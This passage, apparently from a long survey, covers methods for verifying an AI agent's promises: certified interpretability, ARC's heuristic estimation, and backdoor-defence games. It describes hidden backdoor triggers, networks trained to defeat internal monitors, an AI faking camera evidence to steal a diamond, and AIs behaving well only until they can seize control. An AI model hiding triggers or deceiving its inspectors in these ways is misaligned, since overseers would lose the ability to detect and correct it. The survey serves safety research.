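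The certificate proves that the circuit and the network give nearly the same output for every image in the region, but not that the output is correct. It also doesn't show which computation the network relies on. In a toy example from the paper, a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, always outputs x₂. One circuit inside it passes on x₂. Another computes whether x₁ and x₂ differ, then whether the result differs from x₁, which also gives x₂. Both circuits match the network on all four possible inputs.

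*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to attention in language models. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) that spot repeated words. Zhang and colleagues represented every permitted change to the input as a geometric set, then used the fact that attention weights sum to 1 to work out the outputs the layer could produce from it. The result shows whether any change in the set could make a different word receive the most attention.

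They used 60 prompts that repeat a name. Without any changes, one head behaved as described on all 60 prompts and the other on 36. The researchers then allowed each number that encodes the words to change by up to 0.0005. They could still certify the first head on all 60 prompts, but the second on only one, although both heads had carried the same label. When they allowed changes of up to 0.002, they could not certify either head on any prompt.

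These regions allow changes of only 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word. The certificate therefore covers the original sentence and otherwise only inputs that nobody could type. Zhang and colleagues also tried a much larger region, spanning five paraphrases of a sentence, in a small model called BERT-tiny. For this region, they could certify the most-attended word in 43 to 57 per cent of cases for one head and 0 to 57 per cent for the other.

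Beyond the first layer, the method estimates the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor. The researchers searched 450 cases for a counterexample and found none, but an estimate from samples is weaker than a proof. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified which word received the most attention in the second layer in 41 per cent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. For the final output of GPT-2 small, they certified that the predicted next word would stay the same in 20 of 50 cases.

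Neither kind of certificate covers choices in new situations. Even if a proof correctly shows that a circuit matches the committer's network on inputs close to a thousand histories from wet years, the committer could still break the pact in a drought.

### Bounding everything the explanation leaves out

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid a separate error term for every interaction. The idea comes from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale and work out how much the finer details matter. For example, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because the molecules' individual motions average out.

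The proposal is to sort a network's features by how much they affect a given behaviour, keep the important ones, and prove a limit on the combined effect of the rest. The proof would guarantee that, given the important features, no disturbance among the others can change the behaviour by more than ε. If this worked, it would solve the problem that defeated the shorter proofs for the network that picks the largest number.

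The approach is so far a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues have not certified a network of any size. They expect it to work first in toy models, and they accept that networks may not separate into scales as neatly as many physical systems do. In a footnote, they add that they consider only probabilistic limits reasonably achievable. This is a serious weakness for checking promises, because a probabilistic limit could hold even in a network that contained a trigger, since the trigger comes up so rarely. A strict limit would fail in such a network, because a trigger is a small detail with a large effect, and that failure would warn the inspector.

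### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that no amount of progress in interpretability could be enough, because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that this applies to any such alignment property of an AGI that can carry out arbitrary computations.

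*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a hypothetical agent. If a verifier could always tell whether an agent will keep its promise, someone could write an agent that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

But the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the question can still be answerable for a particular function. For example, logicians can prove that two copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though no algorithm could predict every pair of programs. A partner also doesn't need to be able to verify every network, since it can refuse to deal with any committer whose network it can't verify.

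The theorem also assumes programs with no limit on memory or running time, but a single pass through an ordinary network takes a fixed number of operations. If the input has L bits, an inspector could in principle try all 2^L inputs and get a definite answer, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, but the amount of computation required is an obstacle.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied networks whose output becomes their next input, as happens when a network controls a machine step by step. They worked out how hard it is to decide whether any starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden output. For a single pass, this is already NP-complete, even if no layer has more than four neurons. Running the network on the right input confirms a breach, but no known method quickly finds such an input, or rules it out, in every case. The problem remains NP-complete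 if the number of steps is modest. If the number of steps can be exponentially large compared with the description of the problem, no efficient algorithm can exist. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) gives a similar result for a general class of networks that feed their results back into themselves.

The undecidable case depends on numbers with unlimited precision, because Bournez and colleagues store the network's entire memory in the digits of a few numbers. Real hardware rounds numbers and has finite memory, so a computer could in principle always answer the question. But a machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, which is too many to check for a machine of useful size.

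Rice's theorem is therefore most relevant to agents whose memory and interactions have no fixed limit. Such an agent might keep adding to a file of notes and reading them back for as long as the pact lasts. Melo and colleagues note that each run of the underlying language model can have a fixed limit while the loop around it has none. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable again, though answering it may still take too much computation.

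A promise about each separate action avoids the difficulty with loops. If an inspector could prove that no input makes the network overdraw while the ledger shows that its partner has kept the pact, the proof would hold however many steps the network took. Melo and colleagues suggest the even simpler solution of checking each output before it takes effect and replacing any that fails. At the reservoir, a small program could block withdrawals above the quota unless the ledger recorded an overdraft by the partner. The partner could verify that program without understanding the network, but would also need to know that the ledger was accurate and that the agent had no other way to take water. This works only for promises that someone can turn into a test of individual actions. An agent could still use a series of messages that each looked harmless to persuade a third party to drain the reservoir.

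## Heuristic arguments and surprise accounting

ARC's alternative to proof is to assume that the parts of a network don't interact unless someone has found a reason why they do. This gives a best guess, which changes as people point out more structure.

### Assuming no connection until someone finds one

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A circuit reads three inputs, each independently true half the time, and outputs TRUE if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" both hold. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so if they were independent, both would hold 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. But both conditions use x₂. Taking this into account raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct because the circuit outputs TRUE only when all three inputs are true.

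ARC calls an argument of this kind a heuristic explanation. Mathematicians already reason this way informally. For example, they guess that one in ten digits of π is 0 by treating the digits as random. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic explanation is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure instead of allowing for the worst structure that could exist.

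ARC tried this on the small transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. The estimate follows roughly the same reasoning as the cubic proof, but it approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, as the proof does. It came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But unlike a proven bound, which can only be too low, the estimate can also be too high.

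### Counting surprise in bits

An estimate may be right by luck, and an explanation with enough moving parts can fit anything. ARC's method for grading explanations, surprise accounting, penalises both. It measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

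The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences it relies on, at one bit for each yes-or-no coincidence. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. These correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both are measured in bits, so ARC can add them, and a lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines their two outputs. A final OR gate joins the two halves. Some connections have NOT gates, which flip the value. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

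There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so getting TRUE for all 256 carries 256 bits of surprise.

The final gate is an OR, so it outputs FALSE only if both halves do. On random values, it would output TRUE three-quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, for a total of about 107.25 bits.

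The NOT gates also follow a pattern. On each of the eight connections that come straight from the inputs, exactly one half has a NOT gate. On the seven later connections, either both halves have one or neither does. Corresponding values therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If they then pass through an AND gate in one half and an OR gate in the other, they stay opposite. If the two gates are the same, ARC roughly treats the correlation as lost. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the AND and OR gates, so each case gets a probability of one half, and the correlation halves at every layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last OR gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits. But the 15 matched pairs add 15 bits and the OR gate adds 1, so the total is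 about 107.17 bits, only slightly lower than it was without the NOT-gate pattern.

It becomes valuable once someone notices that, among the other gates, the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. These seven pairs add 7 bits. Since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", opposite inputs to each pair produce opposite outputs, all the way through the circuit. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the final OR gate does too. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

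| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pairing of ANDs with ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, but the best explanation of a behaviour doesn't have to be one. For a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input, ARC would not expect to find a better explanation than treating the output as random. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the best explanation available may be the list itself.

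ARC decides when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. It had made the bottom half of the circuit by copying and negating the top half, so there was nothing left to find. In a trained network, the amount of selection is how far training narrowed down the choice of weights. ARC considers the network fully understood if an explanation's total surprise, in bits, is no greater than that.

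### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 ARC has mostly used a simpler test, which is whether an estimate deduced from the weights is at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC calls an estimate deduced from the weights a mechanistic estimate.

Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the chance of a rare failure. Suppose the agent at the reservoir breaks the pact only when three gauges show particular readings at once, and each reading comes up once in a million decisions. If the readings are independent, the chance of a breach is 10⁻¹⁸. An inspector who knows about the three conditions can estimate this from about three million samples, while observing a breach would take around 10¹⁸. But if a single fault causes all three readings, the true chance is one in a million,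 a trillion times higher.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling. Take a network M with weights θ, and split its input into a context c and random details x. For the pact, c might describe the season and the partner's conduct so far, x might fill in everything else, and M might be 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is the average of M(c, x) over x. The conjecture is that for every network design there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of the weights themselves, such that for every tolerance ε:

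- G takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
- The squared error of G, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of M(c, x) over x, averaged in the same way.
- G is mechanistic.

The time and error limits are what an inspector would get by averaging 1/ε² random runs. The context c prevents π from simply containing the answer, since π would need to contain one for every possible c. Including c also means that the conjecture covers accuracy only on typical questions, not on every question someone might pick.

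ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows what it has in mind. Suppose the known structure of a network with n-bit inputs suggests that it outputs 0 on average. The estimator then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it has found implies that the other inputs resemble those hundred. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation, and the estimator may answer 1 only when it has that explanation. In 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer extended the rule to a network's parts. Two neurons that rise and fall together on a hundred samples might not do so on other inputs. The rule suits checking an agent's promises by inspection, because the agent can't get a low risk estimate just by behaving well in tests.

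ARC believes the conjecture because it thinks patterns have causes. Suppose a circuit with 100-bit inputs outputs 1 on 49 per cent of them, while a simple estimate gives 50 per cent. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the gap, which is too large to be chance. The cause may be that different gates share inputs, and π can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Then π need only identify those bits, and G can check the combinations itself.

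An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. E receives the same random choices as T, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data, and builds the explanation π while T builds the weights. The error limit then applies on average over those random choices as well as over contexts. If E took as long as T, explaining a network would double the time needed to produce it, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. ARC does not expect people to be able to read the explanation. It could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, since only G has to use it.

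However, a method that only matched sampling would not expose a rare trigger. If the trigger has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and the budget is a million runs, the variance is about 10⁻⁷, so the conjecture allows a squared error of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹³, or a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. That is three times the trigger's probability, so an estimate of zero would pass. ARC hopes that a method that can match sampling on every network will far outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

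### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's main success so far came in May 2026 with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies MLPs, which are plain stacks of layers. Each layer applies a nonlinear activation function, by default ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs and weights are random numbers from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network.

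Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's activations in turn, without running the network on any input. It describes these distributions with cumulants, a series of increasingly detailed statistics. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm uses simple algebra to calculate how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants. It replaces the activation function with a polynomial that fits best where the activations are most likely to fall. Its estimate is the average it calculates for the last layer's output. If the algorithm keeps cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n, the number of neurons per layer, grows.

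Running a network of width n once takes about n² operations, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², for a total of about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method needs only about n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and squared-error targets of about 1/n² or smaller. It also ignores constant factors, so the speedup at width 256 won't necessarily be 256-fold.

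They measured the gain at that width with ReLU networks, using about 17 billion random runs per network to find the true averages. To reach the same error as sampling, the algorithm needed around a thousandth of the computation with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it kept cumulants up to fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In wall-clock time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

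Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on rare events, which matter more for guarantees. They replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Its error stayed under 30 per cent for probabilities around one in 570,000, where sampling with the same computation does worse than always guessing zero. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million.

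A trigger that occurs once in ten million decisions would fall within that range, but these networks had no triggers. In a random network, a value exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to add up, and broad statistics capture this well. A trained trigger could depend on one exact combination of inputs and leave those statistics almost unchanged.

The result covers only untrained networks, which do nothing useful. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the estimate with each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm would discard them. ARC proposes using an explanation to identify which ones to keep.

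If this worked, developers could also train networks on the estimates. In ordinary training, a network learns only from the cases that come up, which may never include a disaster that occurs once in a billion inputs. With an estimate of the disaster's probability, developers could train the network to reduce that estimate even if the disaster never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues have tried a simple version, training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

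Depth is an obstacle even for random networks. In June 2026, ARC and the contest-hosting company AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to improve on ARC's algorithm. The warm-up round used random networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the next round increased the depth to 32 and brought the prize money to over $150,000. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, within a fixed computation budget. ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid sampling entirely.

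### AlgZoo

Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. In *AlgZoo* (January 2026), ARC published a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights) and described its attempts to understand three of them. These three read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It scores each position and picks the one with the higher score. Because it uses only multiplication, addition and ReLU, with no added constants, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are fixed positive coefficients. A perfect network would change its answer exactly on the line x₀ = x₁. That line passes through two of the wedges, where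 a₀ and a₁ are equal to within one part in 2¹¹. In the other four wedges, it is enough that the appropriate coefficient is larger.

The network can therefore be wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. These near ties make up about one in 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The calculation took a handful of operations, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

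- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four wedges away from the line
- 22 bits for the near equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two, at 11 bits each.

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training did, so it counts the network as fully understood. ARC could also write a perfect version by hand, which computes x₁ − x₀ with every weight set to 1 or −1.

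The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking each region separately was no longer good enough, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC instead used approximate symmetries to handle many regions at once. Its estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands the network.

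ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. It worked out approximately what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others compute a maximum that excludes a different entry. This is a sensible way to find the second largest number, and ARC used it to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to untangle, and ARC did not match them to neurons in its handmade version. ARC also could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. It would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough.

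Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be "a huge milestone". A reader replied that they had computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private. The reader's figure matches a sampled one to all six decimal places, but sampling would need more than a hundred billion runs to be that precise. The calculation may therefore have categorized errors that sampling had already found instead of predicting them.

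### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, described the obstacles to this plan in three posts in 2025. ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

Some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and its weights contain no deeper reason. ARC has to accept such facts as given, but Matolcsi doubted that it could say where to stop accepting them. Someone could also accept as given that an agent behaves well whenever people ask it to, which would make the explanation worthless as a safeguard.

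Such facts also affect probability estimates. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, imagines a model that misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts and they are independent, all three appear together in about one in 125 billion prompts. But unkind people may also be untruthful, and nobody can learn from the model's weights how often they are.

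Mark Xu of ARC replied that training already has to determine which facts to memorise and which to derive from others, without anyone specifying the division. He argued that an explanation developed alongside the network could treat as basic only what training treated as basic, which would not include deceiving people. Matolcsi answered that a preference for simplicity may explain why training works but does not ensure that the explanation will reveal a scheming model. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, first suggested that a good theory of heuristic arguments would be useful even without a solution to this problem. He later conceded that every realistic application would face it, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

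Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely computation and to accept only simple facts about the world. For example, ARC would accept without explanation that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would have to explain it. Winer adds that training may have shaped a network to fool its inspectors, while nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. An inspector could therefore use samples to learn how often droughts occur, then deduce from the weights what the agent would do in one. This approach is reasonable for droughts, but it fails if an opponent can falsify the gauge readings.

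Another objection concerns what ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses explanations to detect when a network produces a good-looking result for an unusual reason. Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, discusses an AI that guards a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. Normally the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If the AI stole the diamond and faked the pictures, they would show it for a different reason, and the detector should raise an alarm. But the diamond would also be there for an unusual reason if a thief sent a swarm of tiny robots and the AI honestly defeated them with a swarm of its own. A detector strict enough to catch the theft might therefore give constant false alarms, while a looser one might miss it. From one point of view, an AI that had behaved well only to gain power would also still be acting for its usual reason when it began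 to behave badly.

ARC has suggested looking for signs of fakery. If an AI carried out only half of its plan to fake the pictures, one camera might show the diamond and another an empty vault, whereas half of an honest defence would at worst lose the diamond. Matolcsi raises the still unanswered objection that if the thief also tampers with the cameras, half of an honest defence would produce the same mismatch. Winer wrote in 2026 that nobody had managed to turn anomaly detection into a precise conjecture and that work on it had mostly been set aside. Christiano suggests asking instead for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, which is easier to define. This probability would rise sharply when an AI began to seize control, unless the AI could also deceive the investigators.

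Finally, some triggers may be too rare to affect any estimate. Matolcsi's example, which comes from Christiano, is an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a code-breaking challenge. In any set of test inputs that people could construct without knowing the factors, the probability of the factors appearing would be astronomically small, too small to affect training. ARC's answer in *Competing with sampling* is that the estimator must handle distributions that nobody can sample from, so that it could consider inputs containing the factors without knowing what they are. This answer doesn't include a method for doing so.

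Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could estimate small probabilities for large models. As a test, he proposed estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words, to write at least a hundred words that end in "I want to kill you". When he wrote, ARC's methods had done worse than importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for the oversampling. The 2026 result weakens this objection because ARC's method now beats competing methods on random networks, but it doesn't show that anyone could make the ChatGPT estimate.

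Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will discover this within six to twelve months. Matolcsi put the chance of success at roughly zero, and left ARC for that reason.

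### What a partner could do with an estimate

If ARC succeeds and the inspector at the reservoir can run an estimator on the committer's network, the inspector would get a probability but might never learn the decision rule. Christiano explains this with a chess program that sometimes loses on purpose. The estimator would never report that the program had stopped trying, but it would give a lower chance of winning in those games because it accounts for whatever makes the program lose. Similarly, the inspector could estimate how likely the committer is to overdraw in a drought while the inspector keeps its own quota, and compare that with the estimate for a wet year. A large difference would be a sign that the committer responds to falling water, even if no test had included a drought.

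The partner would also need to know where the explanation came from. Because ARC does not require the estimator to check π, a wrong explanation could make a dangerous network look safe, whereas in the compact proofs it could only weaken the guarantee. Suppose a developer tries thousands of networks and keeps one that, by chance, breaks the pact unusually often. An algorithm that tracked the search could record this but could not give a short proof of it, so the estimator would have to accept the record without checking it. ARC calculates that checking would multiply the running time by roughly the number of weights, which it doesn't expect to be feasible. A committer that wrote its own explanation could leave out the trigger, and one that scrambled its weights might prevent anyone else from finding it. The partner, or someone it trusts, would therefore have to run the explaining algorithm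 during training.

If the explanation is trustworthy, the value of the estimate depends on how much the partner could lose. Suppose the estimator puts the chance of a breach at one in ten million per pact. A partner that gains 1 from a kept pact and loses 999,999 from a broken one can accept a chance of up to one in a million, so the estimate could be several times too low without changing the decision. But the estimator may also have missed some structure. If the partner thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of this, and that a breach would then have a one in a thousand chance, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. That is ten times the limit for this pact, but a thousand times below the limit of one in a hundred for a pact where the partner could lose only 99.

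## When the network's designer wants the inspector to be wrong

Researchers who study an ordinary language model can usually assume that nobody built it to mislead them. An inspector can't assume this about a committer's network, because the committer chooses which network to hand over, may know which tools the inspector will use, and gains if the partner believes a false promise.

Being able to choose which network to submit is by itself a large advantage. Suppose an inspection misses only one bad network in a hundred, and the committer can run it in private. If the committer trains a thousand bad networks, about ten will pass, and it can submit one of those. Training can also work against the inspector directly. In experiments, including those in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, it has produced networks that defeat monitors of their internal activity. An inspector's success rate on networks that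 nobody tried to disguise is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on networks a committer submits.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this problem into a game. A backdoor is a change that makes a function behave differently on a secret trigger and normally almost everywhere else. The functions in the game read n bits and output 0 or 1, which could stand for "keep the pact" and "break it". Both players know the class F of permitted functions, such as all networks of a certain design. The game goes as follows:

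1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability. It sees the function's full description, can run it on fresh inputs, and must say which pair it has.

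The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

At the reservoir, f would be a network that keeps the promise and f* one that breaks it in a particular situation. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it comes up, without having to find it beforehand. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown in 2022 that cryptography can hide a backdoor from anyone who examines only the network. A partner who relied on such a defence would have to check every decision before it took effect, rather than just inspect the network once before signing. These checks are worth doing only for promises whose breach isn't obvious from the action itself, since a small program can block the obvious breaches.

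Choosing the trigger at random makes the game easier for the defender. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that rarely disagree and use an input on which they do. Since nothing would mark either function as the original, the defender could only guess which one was backdoored. A real committer can choose its trigger, so a defender that loses the game would also lose to a real committer, but a strategy that wins the game might still fail in practice.

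### When the defender wins

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's chance of losing is proportional to dε, up to the 50 per cent chance it would have by guessing, so the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

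The defender wins by training many new functions to copy the suspect function, each on a fresh set of about 1/(5ε) random examples of its behaviour. At least four times in five, a set contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the copy learns only from the original behaviour. The defender then takes the majority vote of the copies' outputs on the input in question, and flags the input if the result differs from the suspect function's output.

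The proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15dε. If d is 1,000 and the trigger appears once in ten million inputs, this limit is 0.15 per cent. But if d is 124 million, the number of weights in GPT-2 small, the formula guarantees a 90 per cent chance of winning only for triggers rarer than about one in 19 billion. A rarer trigger helps this defender because the copies are less likely to learn from a contaminated example, although it makes ordinary testing harder.

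This strategy depends heavily on the random trigger. If the committer's network has the drought problem and the examples all come from wet years, the copies may learn the same wrong rule. In a drought they would then vote for the breach, and the defender would let it through. ARC similarly worries that when an AI system behaves well only during training, a new model trained from scratch may develop the same problem.

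The voting strategy also takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n and 1/δ. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in F from random examples, an efficient defender can use it to make the copies. But an efficient defender can also win when no efficient algorithm can learn the functions, at least in an idealised model with random functions. Two random functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted f* to choose and the defender wins trivially.

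Decision trees are a more useful example because the defender wins by looking at how the function reached its answer. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender counts the checks and flags the input if there are too many. This requires inputs to be uniformly random, so that a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a leaf that takes k checks to reach.

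Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and f* may differ from f on at most one input in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰. Fewer than one random input in a thousand then goes through 20 or more questions in the original tree, f. The input x* must go through at least 40 questions in f and f* combined, because otherwise the two trees would disagree too often. It almost certainly goes through fewer than 20 in f, so it must go through more than 20 in f*, and the defender catches f* after running the tree once.

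Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and would like to find more of them, but the obvious extension, checking a formula's logic gates for unusual combinations of input values, fails. Thomas Read found two formulas that disagree on only one input, the trigger, yet every gate in the backdoored formula receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. No gate therefore receives an unusual combination, even on the trigger. Writing the same formula in an equivalent form would expose the backdoor, so a defender may have to rewrite a function before inspecting it.

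### Programs that nobody can read

For circuits in general, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This result matters for neural networks because circuits can express essentially the same functions. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, trace the idea to the old goal of a "one-way compiler" that turns programs into equivalent ones that nobody can understand.

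An obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it does. Take two programs of the same size and running time that give the same output on every input. One might compute the quota minus the water already drawn and check whether the result is negative, while the other compares the two numbers directly. After indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) has rewritten both, no efficient method can determine which rewritten program came from which original.

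Many cryptographers doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) was possible. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) recounts that when Aayush Jain described his work on iO at a talk in 2018, a listener said, "But I thought iO doesn't exist?" Jain, Lin and Sahai then showed how to build it from well-studied assumptions. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) describes this as a welcome theoretical result, but with caveats.

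On its own, iO might seem harmless to a partner, since it only disguises differences between programs that behave identically. Christiano and colleagues combined it with a function whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without a secret key. Their proof compares three programs, all obfuscated:

- Program A computes the function with the full key.
- Program B stores the correct answer for x* separately and uses a reduced key for everything else. The reduced key reveals nothing about that answer.
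- Program C is the same as B, except that the stored answer is wrong.

A and B behave identically, so iO makes them indistinguishable. To distinguish B from C, the defender would have to know the correct answer for x*, which looks like a coin flip without the full key. So no efficient defender can tell A, the original, from C, which has a backdoor on one of its 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power would win easily, because ε is so small. The finished program contains enough information to expose the backdoor, but extracting it would take too long.

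This is a worst-case result about a function built to hide a trigger. It does not show that a trained network can hide one this well, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. But a committer isn't limited to ordinary training. The partner could refuse any network it can't read, but ordinary networks are also hard to read, so this would exclude most honest committers too.

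### Watching the network being trained

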